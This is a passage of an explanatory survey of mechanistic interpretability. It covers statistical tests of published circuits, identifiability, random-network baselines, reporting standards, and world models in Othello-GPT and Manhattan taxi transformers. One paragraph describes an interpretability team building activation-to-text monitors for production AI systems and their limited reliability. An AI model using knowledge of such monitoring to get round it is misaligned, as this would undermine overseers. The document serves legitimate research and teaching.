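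To see how the map did this, the researchers moved activations to different points in its two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. One direction separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. For comparison, they mapped a genuine feature, the number of a sentence's subject, and found that singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. The sums did not lie in the regions that changed the answer, which suggests that the map had joined two unrelated signals. The researchers could also use the difference between the two kinds of sum to change answers by amounts other than ten, which would be unexpected of a real carrying mechanism.

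They then removed the two dimensions. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent after removing two random dimensions. The model therefore hardly needs these dimensions to add, although other components may have compensated for their loss. The model might still compute a carry elsewhere, or encode it in a way that a linear map can't find.

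## How can one tell whether a mechanistic explanation is correct?

Passing one test is not enough to show that a mechanistic explanation is correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, a variable thought to represent the carry in addition passed an interchange intervention test, yet the model added almost as well without it. A proposed mechanism should reproduce the model's behaviour, include only parts that contribute to it, do better than rival explanations and random baselines, and predict what the model will do on new inputs.

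An explanation can look good on some of these standards and still be doubtful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and published explanations of the same model. Each explanation seemed valid, but the two mechanisms contradict each other. To choose between such rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow criteria from the philosophy of science. They separate how well an explanation fits the data its authors had from how well it fits data that came later. They also favour explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score:

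hv(*E*) = log P(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

Here *k* measures complexity. Suppose researchers claim that an attention head copies names, then find that it fails on names of four or more syllables. Adding an exception for long names improves the fit but makes the explanation more complex, so the exception is justified only if the better fit outweighs the added complexity. The formula won't settle every dispute, because different measures of complexity can rank explanations differently.

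### Testing published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned some of these standards into statistical tests. The circuit hypothesis is that a language model implements each capability mainly through a small subnetwork. In this study, a circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and MLPs. If the hypothesis is right, an ideal circuit should do its task as well as the whole model, the rest of the model should be unable to do that task, and every connection in the circuit should contribute.

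A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only if the data would be very unlikely under it. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect, but in these three tests it is that the circuit is ideal.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60 percent of inputs | The circuit and the model perform differently |
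| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | The rest of the model still carries information about the task |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing an irrelevant one over 90 percent of the time | The circuit contains an unnecessary connection |

The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant connections, but nobody knows in advance which connections are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore added random paths to the circuit and assumed that the new connections did nothing useful. They also made the significance threshold stricter as the number of tests grew. With 100 connections and an overall error rate of 5 percent, the threshold for each connection is 0.05 percent.

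The tests covered six circuits. Two were hard-coded by compiling a program into the network's weights, so the right circuit was known. One reverses a sequence and the other computes what proportion of the tokens are "x". Researchers had discovered the other four in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The fourth is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

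| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still approximate the model well, because the test counts how often the circuit beats the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 lower on every input would fail, although it would be an excellent approximation for most purposes. A bad circuit can also pass if there is too little data to detect its faults, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

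They also ran easier tests that compare each circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the full model's scores significantly better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30 percent. These circuits are clearly not arbitrary, but removing about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, or about half of those in the greater-than circuit, did not make the match noticeably worse.

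A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is not enough to show that the circuit is right. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing activations throughout the model with those from another prompt lowered performance less than replacing them only in the circuit. Setting the activations to zero instead did not produce this result.

### Several explanations for one network

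Testing one circuit doesn't show whether a different circuit would also pass. To find out, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* used a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether the inputs are both 1 or both 0, and output 1 if neither is true.

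The researchers first tried every possible subnetwork and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. In a second search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 arrangements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including some for each algorithm.

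These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. In another XOR network, four algorithms fitted perfectly, but two of them used the same neurons and differed only in reversing what each neuron stood for. One algorithm had "not both inputs are 1" and "at least one input is 1", and the other had "both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". Few people would call those rival mechanisms. Other differences in the same network are real, since either of two neurons could hold the value "at least one input is 1", and so there are two right answers to the question of where the network stores it.

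As the networks' layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger. Keeping only the simplest circuits still left more than one candidate.

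If two explanations of a network predict the same results for every intervention anyone might make, it doesn't matter which one we choose. Physicists likewise use whichever of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics is convenient, because the two describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. But if a developer wants to disable a dangerous ability and knows of only one of two mechanisms that can produce it, removing that one could leave the ability intact. Similarly, when researchers ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over.

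### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, testing 1,000 places with no real effect should produce about 50 false positives.

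*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and a deeper one. Its demonstration uses an untrained copy of BERT with random weights. When the network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but it doesn't remove the probe's success, probably because even a random network gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different activations, and a probe can learn the difference.

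The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on many randomised copies of the network. If *B* is the number of copies, the p-value is:

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

If four of 100 copies match or beat the real network, *p* is 5/101, or just under 0.05. With 20 copies, *p* is below 0.05 only if the real network beats them all.

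On 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model, although the gap tended to widen in later layers. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the randomised copies. A probe's success on the other layers is therefore poor evidence that BERT's training put part-of-speech information there. Those layers may still contain it, since much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words.

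Beating a random network is a weak test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising one part of the network, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels or using a copy from partway through training. These baselines rule out different alternative explanations. For example, a copy from early in training can show whether the proposed mechanism appeared before the model could do the task, as the perfect matches for untrained Pythia models did.

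No baseline helps when several explanations of a trained network fit equally well. The paper treats this as a problem of identifiability, a term from statistics for whether the available data could single out one answer. An explanation *e* has to answer a set of questions *q* about the network, such as what it would output after a given patch. Its error is:

*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer *e* gives to *q*)

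Here *D* measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. When interchange interventions are scored as right or wrong, 1 − *L* is the interchange intervention accuracy.

This framing suggests two remedies. If the candidates are too flexible, researchers can restrict them, for example by allowing only linear maps. If the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own, researchers can ask more questions, such as what happens when two components are disabled together. Asking fewer questions never helps, because an explanation that is correct on all of them is also correct on any subset. If several explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them, along with how much the result varies across datasets and random seeds.

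### Testing the methods themselves

A test is informative only if wrong explanations tend to fail it. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) recommends severe tests, which a false hypothesis would very probably fail. The philosopher Deborah Mayo proposed such tests, and cognitive neuroscientists have recently begun to use them. Suppose we think an explanation is as likely to be right as wrong, and right explanations pass a test 95 percent of the time. If wrong ones pass 90 percent of the time, a pass raises our confidence only from 50 to 51 percent. If wrong ones pass 10 percent of the time, a pass raises it to 90 percent.

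By this standard, a search that uses unrestricted alignment maps is hardly a test, and patching a subspace is a weak test if it can activate a dormant pathway. Vilas and colleagues also want a hypothesis to make predictions that would not hold for an untrained model or a plausible rival mechanism. They suggest checking methods on systems whose design is known.

Tracr, a tool from 2023, makes such systems by compiling programs written in a small language called RASP into transformer weights, as in the two hard-coded circuits above. These weights look nothing like those that training produces. InterpBench therefore trains new networks to follow the same programs, using interchange interventions to keep each variable in its assigned place. The training also penalises any influence on the answer from parts outside the circuit. The resulting networks have weights and activations much more like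 those of ordinarily trained models, and researchers still know which component does what.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of these networks to test AI agents as interpretability researchers. The agents knew which components formed each circuit, 163 in total, but had to work out what each one did by observing it, proposing a role and testing that proposal with interventions. For example, one network computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP in its first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

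The best scores among the four models tested were 79 percent for assigning a component to one of five general roles and 83 percent for identifying the network's overall task. Describing exactly what a component did was harder, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They more often went wrong afterwards, by planning incomplete tests, writing code that failed or leaving a hypothesis unresolved. Human researchers often have the same difficulty, and more recent models may do better.

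Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object task because agents might know its circuit from published papers. Networks with known answers are less realistic, because they were built to contain one neat algorithm, while an ordinary model may have learned several overlapping ones.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) mostly compares methods on ordinary language models. One track tests how well methods find the circuit for a task such as arithmetic or identifying the indirect object. The other tests how well they find where a model stores a given variable. Distributed alignment search did best on the second track. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, did no better than the model's raw neurons.

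That result was useful because many researchers had hoped that these dictionary entries, known as features, would be the natural units of explanation. But the correct mechanism isn't known for most of the models in MIB. The benchmark scores circuits by how well they preserve or reproduce the model's behaviour, and variables by interchange interventions, so it can't show that the top-scoring method found the only mechanism, or the right one.

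### Assumptions and margins of error

Three papers from 2026 propose reporting standards. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) takes its standard from econometrics, where researchers who make a causal claim are expected to say what must be true for their data to show it. Lin and Liu propose that researchers who make a causal claim about a model should say that it is causal, name the strategy behind it and list the assumptions. They should also test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

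An audit of ten papers distinguishes validation from identification. A patch that restores the right answer validates a proposed circuit, meaning that the result is consistent with the proposal. It identifies the circuit only if further assumptions hold, such as that the patch did not open up another pathway. Eight of the ten papers wholly or partly substituted a validation score for a statement of such assumptions. These assumptions can be wrong. For example, papers had assumed that sparse autoencoders recover a model's own features, but a later study found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

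Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers, and report that none has a section on its identification assumptions. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which weakens this evidence because an abstract rarely shows what sections a paper has. They also agreed only 57 percent of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. The proposal doesn't depend on these numbers, though, because a reader can't check an assumption that nobody has stated.

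*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) calls for claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Suppose a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. If all the doctors in their examples are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron might respond to either profession or gender. Only a response to profession would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. The researchers' claim becomes falsifiable once they state how the neuron should respond to a man who is not a doctor.

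Results can fail to reproduce in a similar way. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on chat conversations and found a feature for refusing requests. The feature did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

The third proposal concerns sampling. Researchers often watch a score as it comes in and stop when it looks convincing, which makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with, say, 95 percent probability, so researchers can check the score as often as they like.

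This protection has a cost. For a score between 0 and 1 and a fixed sample of *n* tests, a standard 95 percent interval extends on each side by:

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2*n*))

For 2,000 tests, that is about 0.03. A simple confidence sequence spreads the permitted 5 percent chance of error over every possible stopping point, and its margin after 2,000 tests is about 0.07.

A better version treats each possible average *m* as something to bet against. The bettor starts with one dollar and, before each test, chooses a stake λ on whether the next score *B* will be above or below *m*. After *n* tests, the bettor has:

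*K*(*m*) = (1 + λ₁(*B*₁ − *m*)) × … × (1 + λ*ₙ*(*B**ₙ* − *m*))

If *m* is the true average, no betting strategy makes money in expectation, so a bettor who starts with one dollar has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The interval therefore excludes any value of *m* against which the bettor reaches 20 dollars. It narrows much faster when the scores vary little, as they often do for good circuits. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the margin after 2,000 tests was about 0.005.

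Asiaee used this method on circuits of different sizes for that task. It took 357 tests to establish that patching a circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 95 percent of the clean behaviour on average, counting any recovery above 100 percent as 100. Establishing this for a circuit of only three heads took 840 tests. Both claims are statistically sound, so we can't use the statistics to decide which circuit is the better explanation. Asiaee states that the method reliably estimates a chosen score but does not show that the score captures the mechanism.

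The score also depends on which interventions researchers choose. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, one simplified version with half the units of a layer agreed with the original 99 percent of the time when each remaining unit had a 10 percent chance of having its value replaced with its value on another image. Agreement fell to 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Calling a simplified version faithful therefore means little unless researchers specify the interventions they used.

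### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

If researchers know how a model does a task, they should be able to predict when it will fail. This is a demanding test because they have to commit to a prediction before they see the result, and the inputs can be out of distribution, meaning unlike any used to develop the explanation.

Huang and colleagues, who gave models the price-checking task described earlier, provide some of the best evidence. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), they tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method intervenes on the model to check whether it is computing the variables of a known algorithm on the new input. The other reads those variables' values from the activations. Both worked well on familiar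 kinds of input, and on unfamiliar ones they did better than methods using features with no established causal role. A variable that the model uses to get its answer is more likely to stay informative when the inputs change than a feature that only correlates with success.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether anything visible in a network on familiar inputs could predict which rule it would follow on new kinds of input. They independently trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial classification task and found that the networks followed several different rules on the new inputs. Networks whose attention followed the hierarchical structure of familiar inputs tended to apply a hierarchical rule to new ones. This held even for networks in which ablating those attention patterns showed that the rule did not depend on them.

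A feature can predict behaviour without producing it, perhaps because the same training conditions favour both. Successful prediction therefore supports a mechanistic explanation only if the prediction comes from the mechanism. The evidence is more convincing when features with a causal role predict behaviour better than features without one, as Huang and colleagues found, and when interventions support the same explanation.

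A competition held in 2026 tests prediction on much harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) takes its problems from mathematical olympiads and its models from leading entries in the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Each case is a problem that a model has solved, and competitors predict whether the model would still be right after a specified kind of change to the problem.

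To make the altered versions, mathematicians write each solution as a short program. For example, one problem gives the sides of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment, so the organisers can change the sides, within limits that keep the problem sound, and use the program to compute the new answer. If the model gets most of the altered versions wrong, the organisers label its original success as not robust. They leave out unclear cases. They planned to use 180 problems, half of them never published, and at least eight models, which would give about 1,200 cases for developing methods and 240 for the final test.

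The organisers tried two simple methods on one model. A probe on its activations was right 58 percent of the time, plus or minus 7.5 points, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier based on signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned reached 69 percent, plus or minus 10 points. Neither method explains how the model solved anything, and the classifier is not meant to. The rules also let competitors use any signal, including those from outside the model's internals, so a high score would not by itself show that mechanistic explanations are correct. It would be stronger evidence if methods based on a proposed mechanism beat methods based on confidence alone. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for later that month.

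### How complete does an explanation have to be?

Most of the explanations in this section cover one narrow task, but some researchers had hoped to explain everything a model does. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team was shifting its focus away from that goal because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to reach. The team now prioritises safety work that can produce results within 18 months. It is finding that translating a model's internal activity into text is tractable. Anthropic is building monitors for its production systems on tools that do this, though the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

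This decision reflects priorities and doesn't show that complete explanations are impossible. A partial explanation can also be correct, and may be enough for monitoring. But a fluent sentence about what a model is "thinking" is easier to believe than a table of activations, and its fluency doesn't make it more likely to be true. Researchers can test such a sentence like any other hypothesis, by changing the activity it describes and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. They can also check whether the tool that generated it produces equally plausible sentences for a network with random weights.

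## Do transformers trained on sequences build models of the world?

A network trained only to continue lists of the turns that taxis made may learn just which turns usually follow which, or it may form something like a street map. Such a map would be a world model, an internal representation that mirrors the structure of an environment and that the system uses to predict or act. Researchers often look for world models in networks trained on games and routes, because in these settings they know the true state of the environment after every move.

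Arguments about world models often conflate three claims. The first is that researchers can decode the state of the environment, such as a taxi's position, from the network's activations. The second is that the network uses this information to choose its output. The third is that all the network's outputs fit a single coherent environment, with the same streets in the same places whatever route the taxi took. A network can pass tests of the first two claims and still produce outputs that don't fit a single environment.

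### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from the moves so far. Each move was one token naming a square, such as C5. The training data did not include the board, the colours of the discs or the rules.

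After training on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT gave an illegal move as its top prediction only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained copy. To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

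They then tried to read the board from the activations. A multilayer probe misclassified only 1.7 percent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 25 percent on an untrained network. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4 percent, not much better than their 26.7 percent on the untrained network.

To test whether the network uses the board, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. There were 0.12 errors per board on average, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 if the edits had done nothing. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, with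 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board, since it can't have learned the right moves for those boards from examples.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next, and a linear probe can't combine the owner with the turn to work out the colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 75 percent for colours. Editing the board also became simpler, since adding one vector to the residual stream at each layer changed a disc's owner with 0.10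 errors per board, about as few as the original method.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the board does not explain everything the network does. If Othello-GPT always worked out the board before the legal moves, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. But from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read a fully correct board, and this became more common towards the end. By then most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the board also worked in these late positions, which shows that the network was still using it.

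Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Like Othello-GPT, all seven learned the layout of the board, and their features for it were very similar.

### A board made of many small rules

Othello-GPT has only eight layers in which to carry out successive steps, so it can't update the board after every move of a game that may last 60 moves, as a person would. Researchers who traced its calculations in 2024 found evidence that it uses many local rules instead. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. This is a good guess, since the move may have trapped the discs next to A4, but it is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. The neuron does not apply the rule anywhere else on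 the board. Other neurons respond to specific arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes rules that are closer to those of Othello. Each rule checks whether a specific number of "mine" discs lie in a specific direction, followed by a "yours" disc, which is the condition for trapping the "mine" discs.

These findings count against the idea that Othello-GPT learned one compact procedure for computing the whole board, though they don't rule out that it has such a procedure as well. A transformer has no loop for applying one rule to each square in turn, so it may need many copies of similar rules. The findings don't count against the idea that the model represents the board internally, because the rules still produce a nearly perfect board representation, and changing that representation changes the moves the model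 predicts.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) judge world models by behaviour. They assume that the environment is a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule that, for each state and token, either gives the next state or marks the token as illegal. In Othello, a state is a board position. For a taxi, it is the current intersection and the destination.

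By their definition, a network has recovered the automaton if it gives more than negligible probability to all the sequences that the automaton allows and no others. They prove that this is equivalent to predicting exactly the right set of legal next tokens after every possible sequence. A network whose predictions are almost always legal can still be far from recovering the automaton.

Their counterexample is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs tall, its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of states.

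The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, suggests a better test. It implies that any two distinct states of a minimal automaton allow different sets of continuations, but the shortest continuation allowed by only one of them may be long. Suppose two boards are identical except that the first column has three free spaces on one and four on the other. The same next moves are legal on both boards, but dropping four discs, one after another, into the first column is legal only on the board with four free spaces.

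Vafa and colleagues build two tests on this idea. Sequence distinction takes two sequences that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second:

distinction recall = share of the true separating continuations that the network also allows after the first sequence but not the second

distinction precision = share of the network's own separating continuations that really are legal after the first sequence but not the second

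The Connect-4 model allows everything after every sequence, so its recall is 0.

Sequence compression tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, as it should. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one sequence, and the pair passes only if every token in them has a probability above 1 percent after the other sequence. This standard is strict because 30 continuations of 80 moves contain 2,400 moves. If each move had an independent one in 2,400 chance of missing the threshold, only about 37 percent of pairs would pass.

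Othello-GPT trained on random games did very well on these tests, with a compression score of 0.98, distinction precision of 0.99 and distinction recall of 1.00. A copy trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27, although a probe could read over 90 percent of squares from its activations. The behavioural tests therefore support the claim that the first network has a world model, and they show a difference between the two networks that was not apparent from the probe results.

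### A taxi in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence listed a ride's origin and destination, then its turns as compass directions. They trained one network on shortest paths, another on shortest paths through versions of the map with altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

| Training data | Legal next turns | Position read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
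|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For new pairs of origin and destination, 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. But when the researchers replaced 10 percent of its turns with random legal ones, only 8 percent of its routes were still valid. The random-walk network was unaffected by random detours at that rate, but its success fell to 51 percent when the researchers replaced 75 percent of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

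They also drew the map implied by each network's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not be explained without one. The random-walk network's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. For comparison, they randomly changed turns in correct routes at the same error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

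Some of the low scores can be explained without assuming a bad map. The tests treat a turn as forbidden if its probability is below 1 percent, and a network trained on shortest paths should give a low probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, so its distinction recall would be low even if it had a perfect map. The detour results are harder to explain in this way. The comparison with random errors rules out independent mistakes, but a network with a good map could still lose track of the taxi's position and then make turns that would be legal somewhere else.

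### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws explained those shapes and also applied to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the laws that explain them. They trained it on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

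Their test examines a network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some rules over others when it learns from a small set of examples that several rules would fit. The researchers fine-tune the network on small datasets in which the answers depend only on the true state of the environment. A network that has learned the environment should then give the same answer whenever the state is the same, and should be able to give different answers when the state differs. For orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Across 100 such datasets, the network often gave similar answers for very different states, and its answers often differed between similar states.

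Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force on a planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law is:

F ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got a different formula each time, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). A simple method given the true states recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

That comparison is not entirely fair, because the simple method was given the masses, whereas the network would have had to infer them. This is hard to do from an orbit, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path around a much heavier star. The researchers partly addressed this by giving the network two force values from each test system, so that it only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its formula was still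 wrong. So the network does not apply Newton's law to forces. It may still have learned a good model of the orbits, as Kepler did, since nothing in its training required it to represent force.

They applied the same test to Othello, giving each board position a random label. A transformer already trained on Othello moves did no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for the same position, and it did worse at distinguishing different positions. Yet it learned other tasks about the board much more easily than the untrained network did. After fine-tuning, for example, it correctly identified which player had more discs 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the untrained network. The random labels may partly explain the difference, because a network that represents the board square by square tends to treat similar arrangements of discs alike. This helps with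 counting discs but hurts when similar positions have unrelated labels.

Networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same next moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Vafa and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks recover only as much of the board as they need to predict the next move.

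### Looking inside the taxi network

Both of these studies inferred what a network had learned from how it behaved. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas instead examined the activations of the random-walk taxi network, which they call TaxiGPT. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from training rides when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average for all intersections. This gave each intersection a direction in the residual stream, which they call its feature. On new rides, matching the activations at layer 18 to the nearest average identified the right intersection 99.7 percent of the time.

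To test whether the network uses this information, they made what they call a teleportation edit. Suppose the taxi is one block west of its destination, so it should go east. The researchers subtract the feature for the taxi's intersection, add the feature for the intersection one block south of the destination, and check whether the network now goes north. In 200 cases, the edit produced the right move for the new position 93 percent of the time. Without the edit, the network never chose that move, and adding a random intersection's feature instead produced it 8 percent of the time.

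A map must record where the streets lead, so the network needs more than the taxi's location to have one. The features do contain each intersection's exits. When Beckmann and colleagues passed a feature directly to the network's output stage, it produced exactly the right legal moves for 99.4 percent of intersections. But knowing the exits doesn't establish which intersection each one leads to, so the researchers ran two more tests.

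The street-steering test inserts the feature of one intersection, gives the network a move and measures which other intersection's feature grows the most. For 76.6 percent of the 8,934 streets tested, the feature that grew the most, out of 4,516 candidates, was that of the intersection the street leads to. The second test uses a linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection from the network's activations. The probes were right 89.2 percent of the time for starting intersections they had not been trained on, compared with 0.03 percent when the targets were shuffled.

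Neither test is conclusive. The features also encode latitude and longitude, so the probes might partly predict the next intersection from geography. The steering test gave inconsistent results in a smaller network, where its success fell late in training while the probes' accuracy rose. Beckmann and colleagues think this is because the test uses an artificial prompt with only one earlier position, and they treat success on it as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a network encodes streets. That is reasonable, but it leaves the causal evidence for the streets weaker than the evidence for the taxi's position.

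The network keeps a running estimate of the position. When the researchers removed information about earlier positions from rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Keeping only the last six positions raised it to 91.7 percent. Removing information about the earlier moves made almost no difference, so the network does not recompute the position from the whole route each time.

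The network chooses between legal moves with a "goal compass", a two-dimensional part of the residual stream whose angle represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers set this angle, the taxi travelled within about 18 degrees of the chosen direction in the median case. When they removed the compass, over 99 percent of moves remained legal, but the network reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away only 23 percent of the time, down from 94 percent.

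### How the network loses its place

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to superposition, in which a network stores features in overlapping directions, rather than to a bad map. Most of the variation among the 4,516 intersection features lies in 244 dimensions, so a strong signal for one intersection partly activates others. Normally the true position's signal is much stronger than the rest. If it weakens while other activity grows, the signal for a wrong intersection can dominate, and the network then favours moves that are legal there.

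The rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their maps make this more likely. The rides' origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in the training data. At some points in these rides, the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go, which hardly ever happens in training. These points make up 5.4 percent of the rides but account for 57.4 percent of the illegal moves.

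The researchers sorted the illegal moves by what was happening in the network just before. They then removed all activity in the position dimensions except the signal for the true intersection, and measured how much this reduced the probability of illegal moves.

| Failure | Share of illegal moves | What happens | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | The feature of a wrong but related intersection becomes the strongest | 80% |
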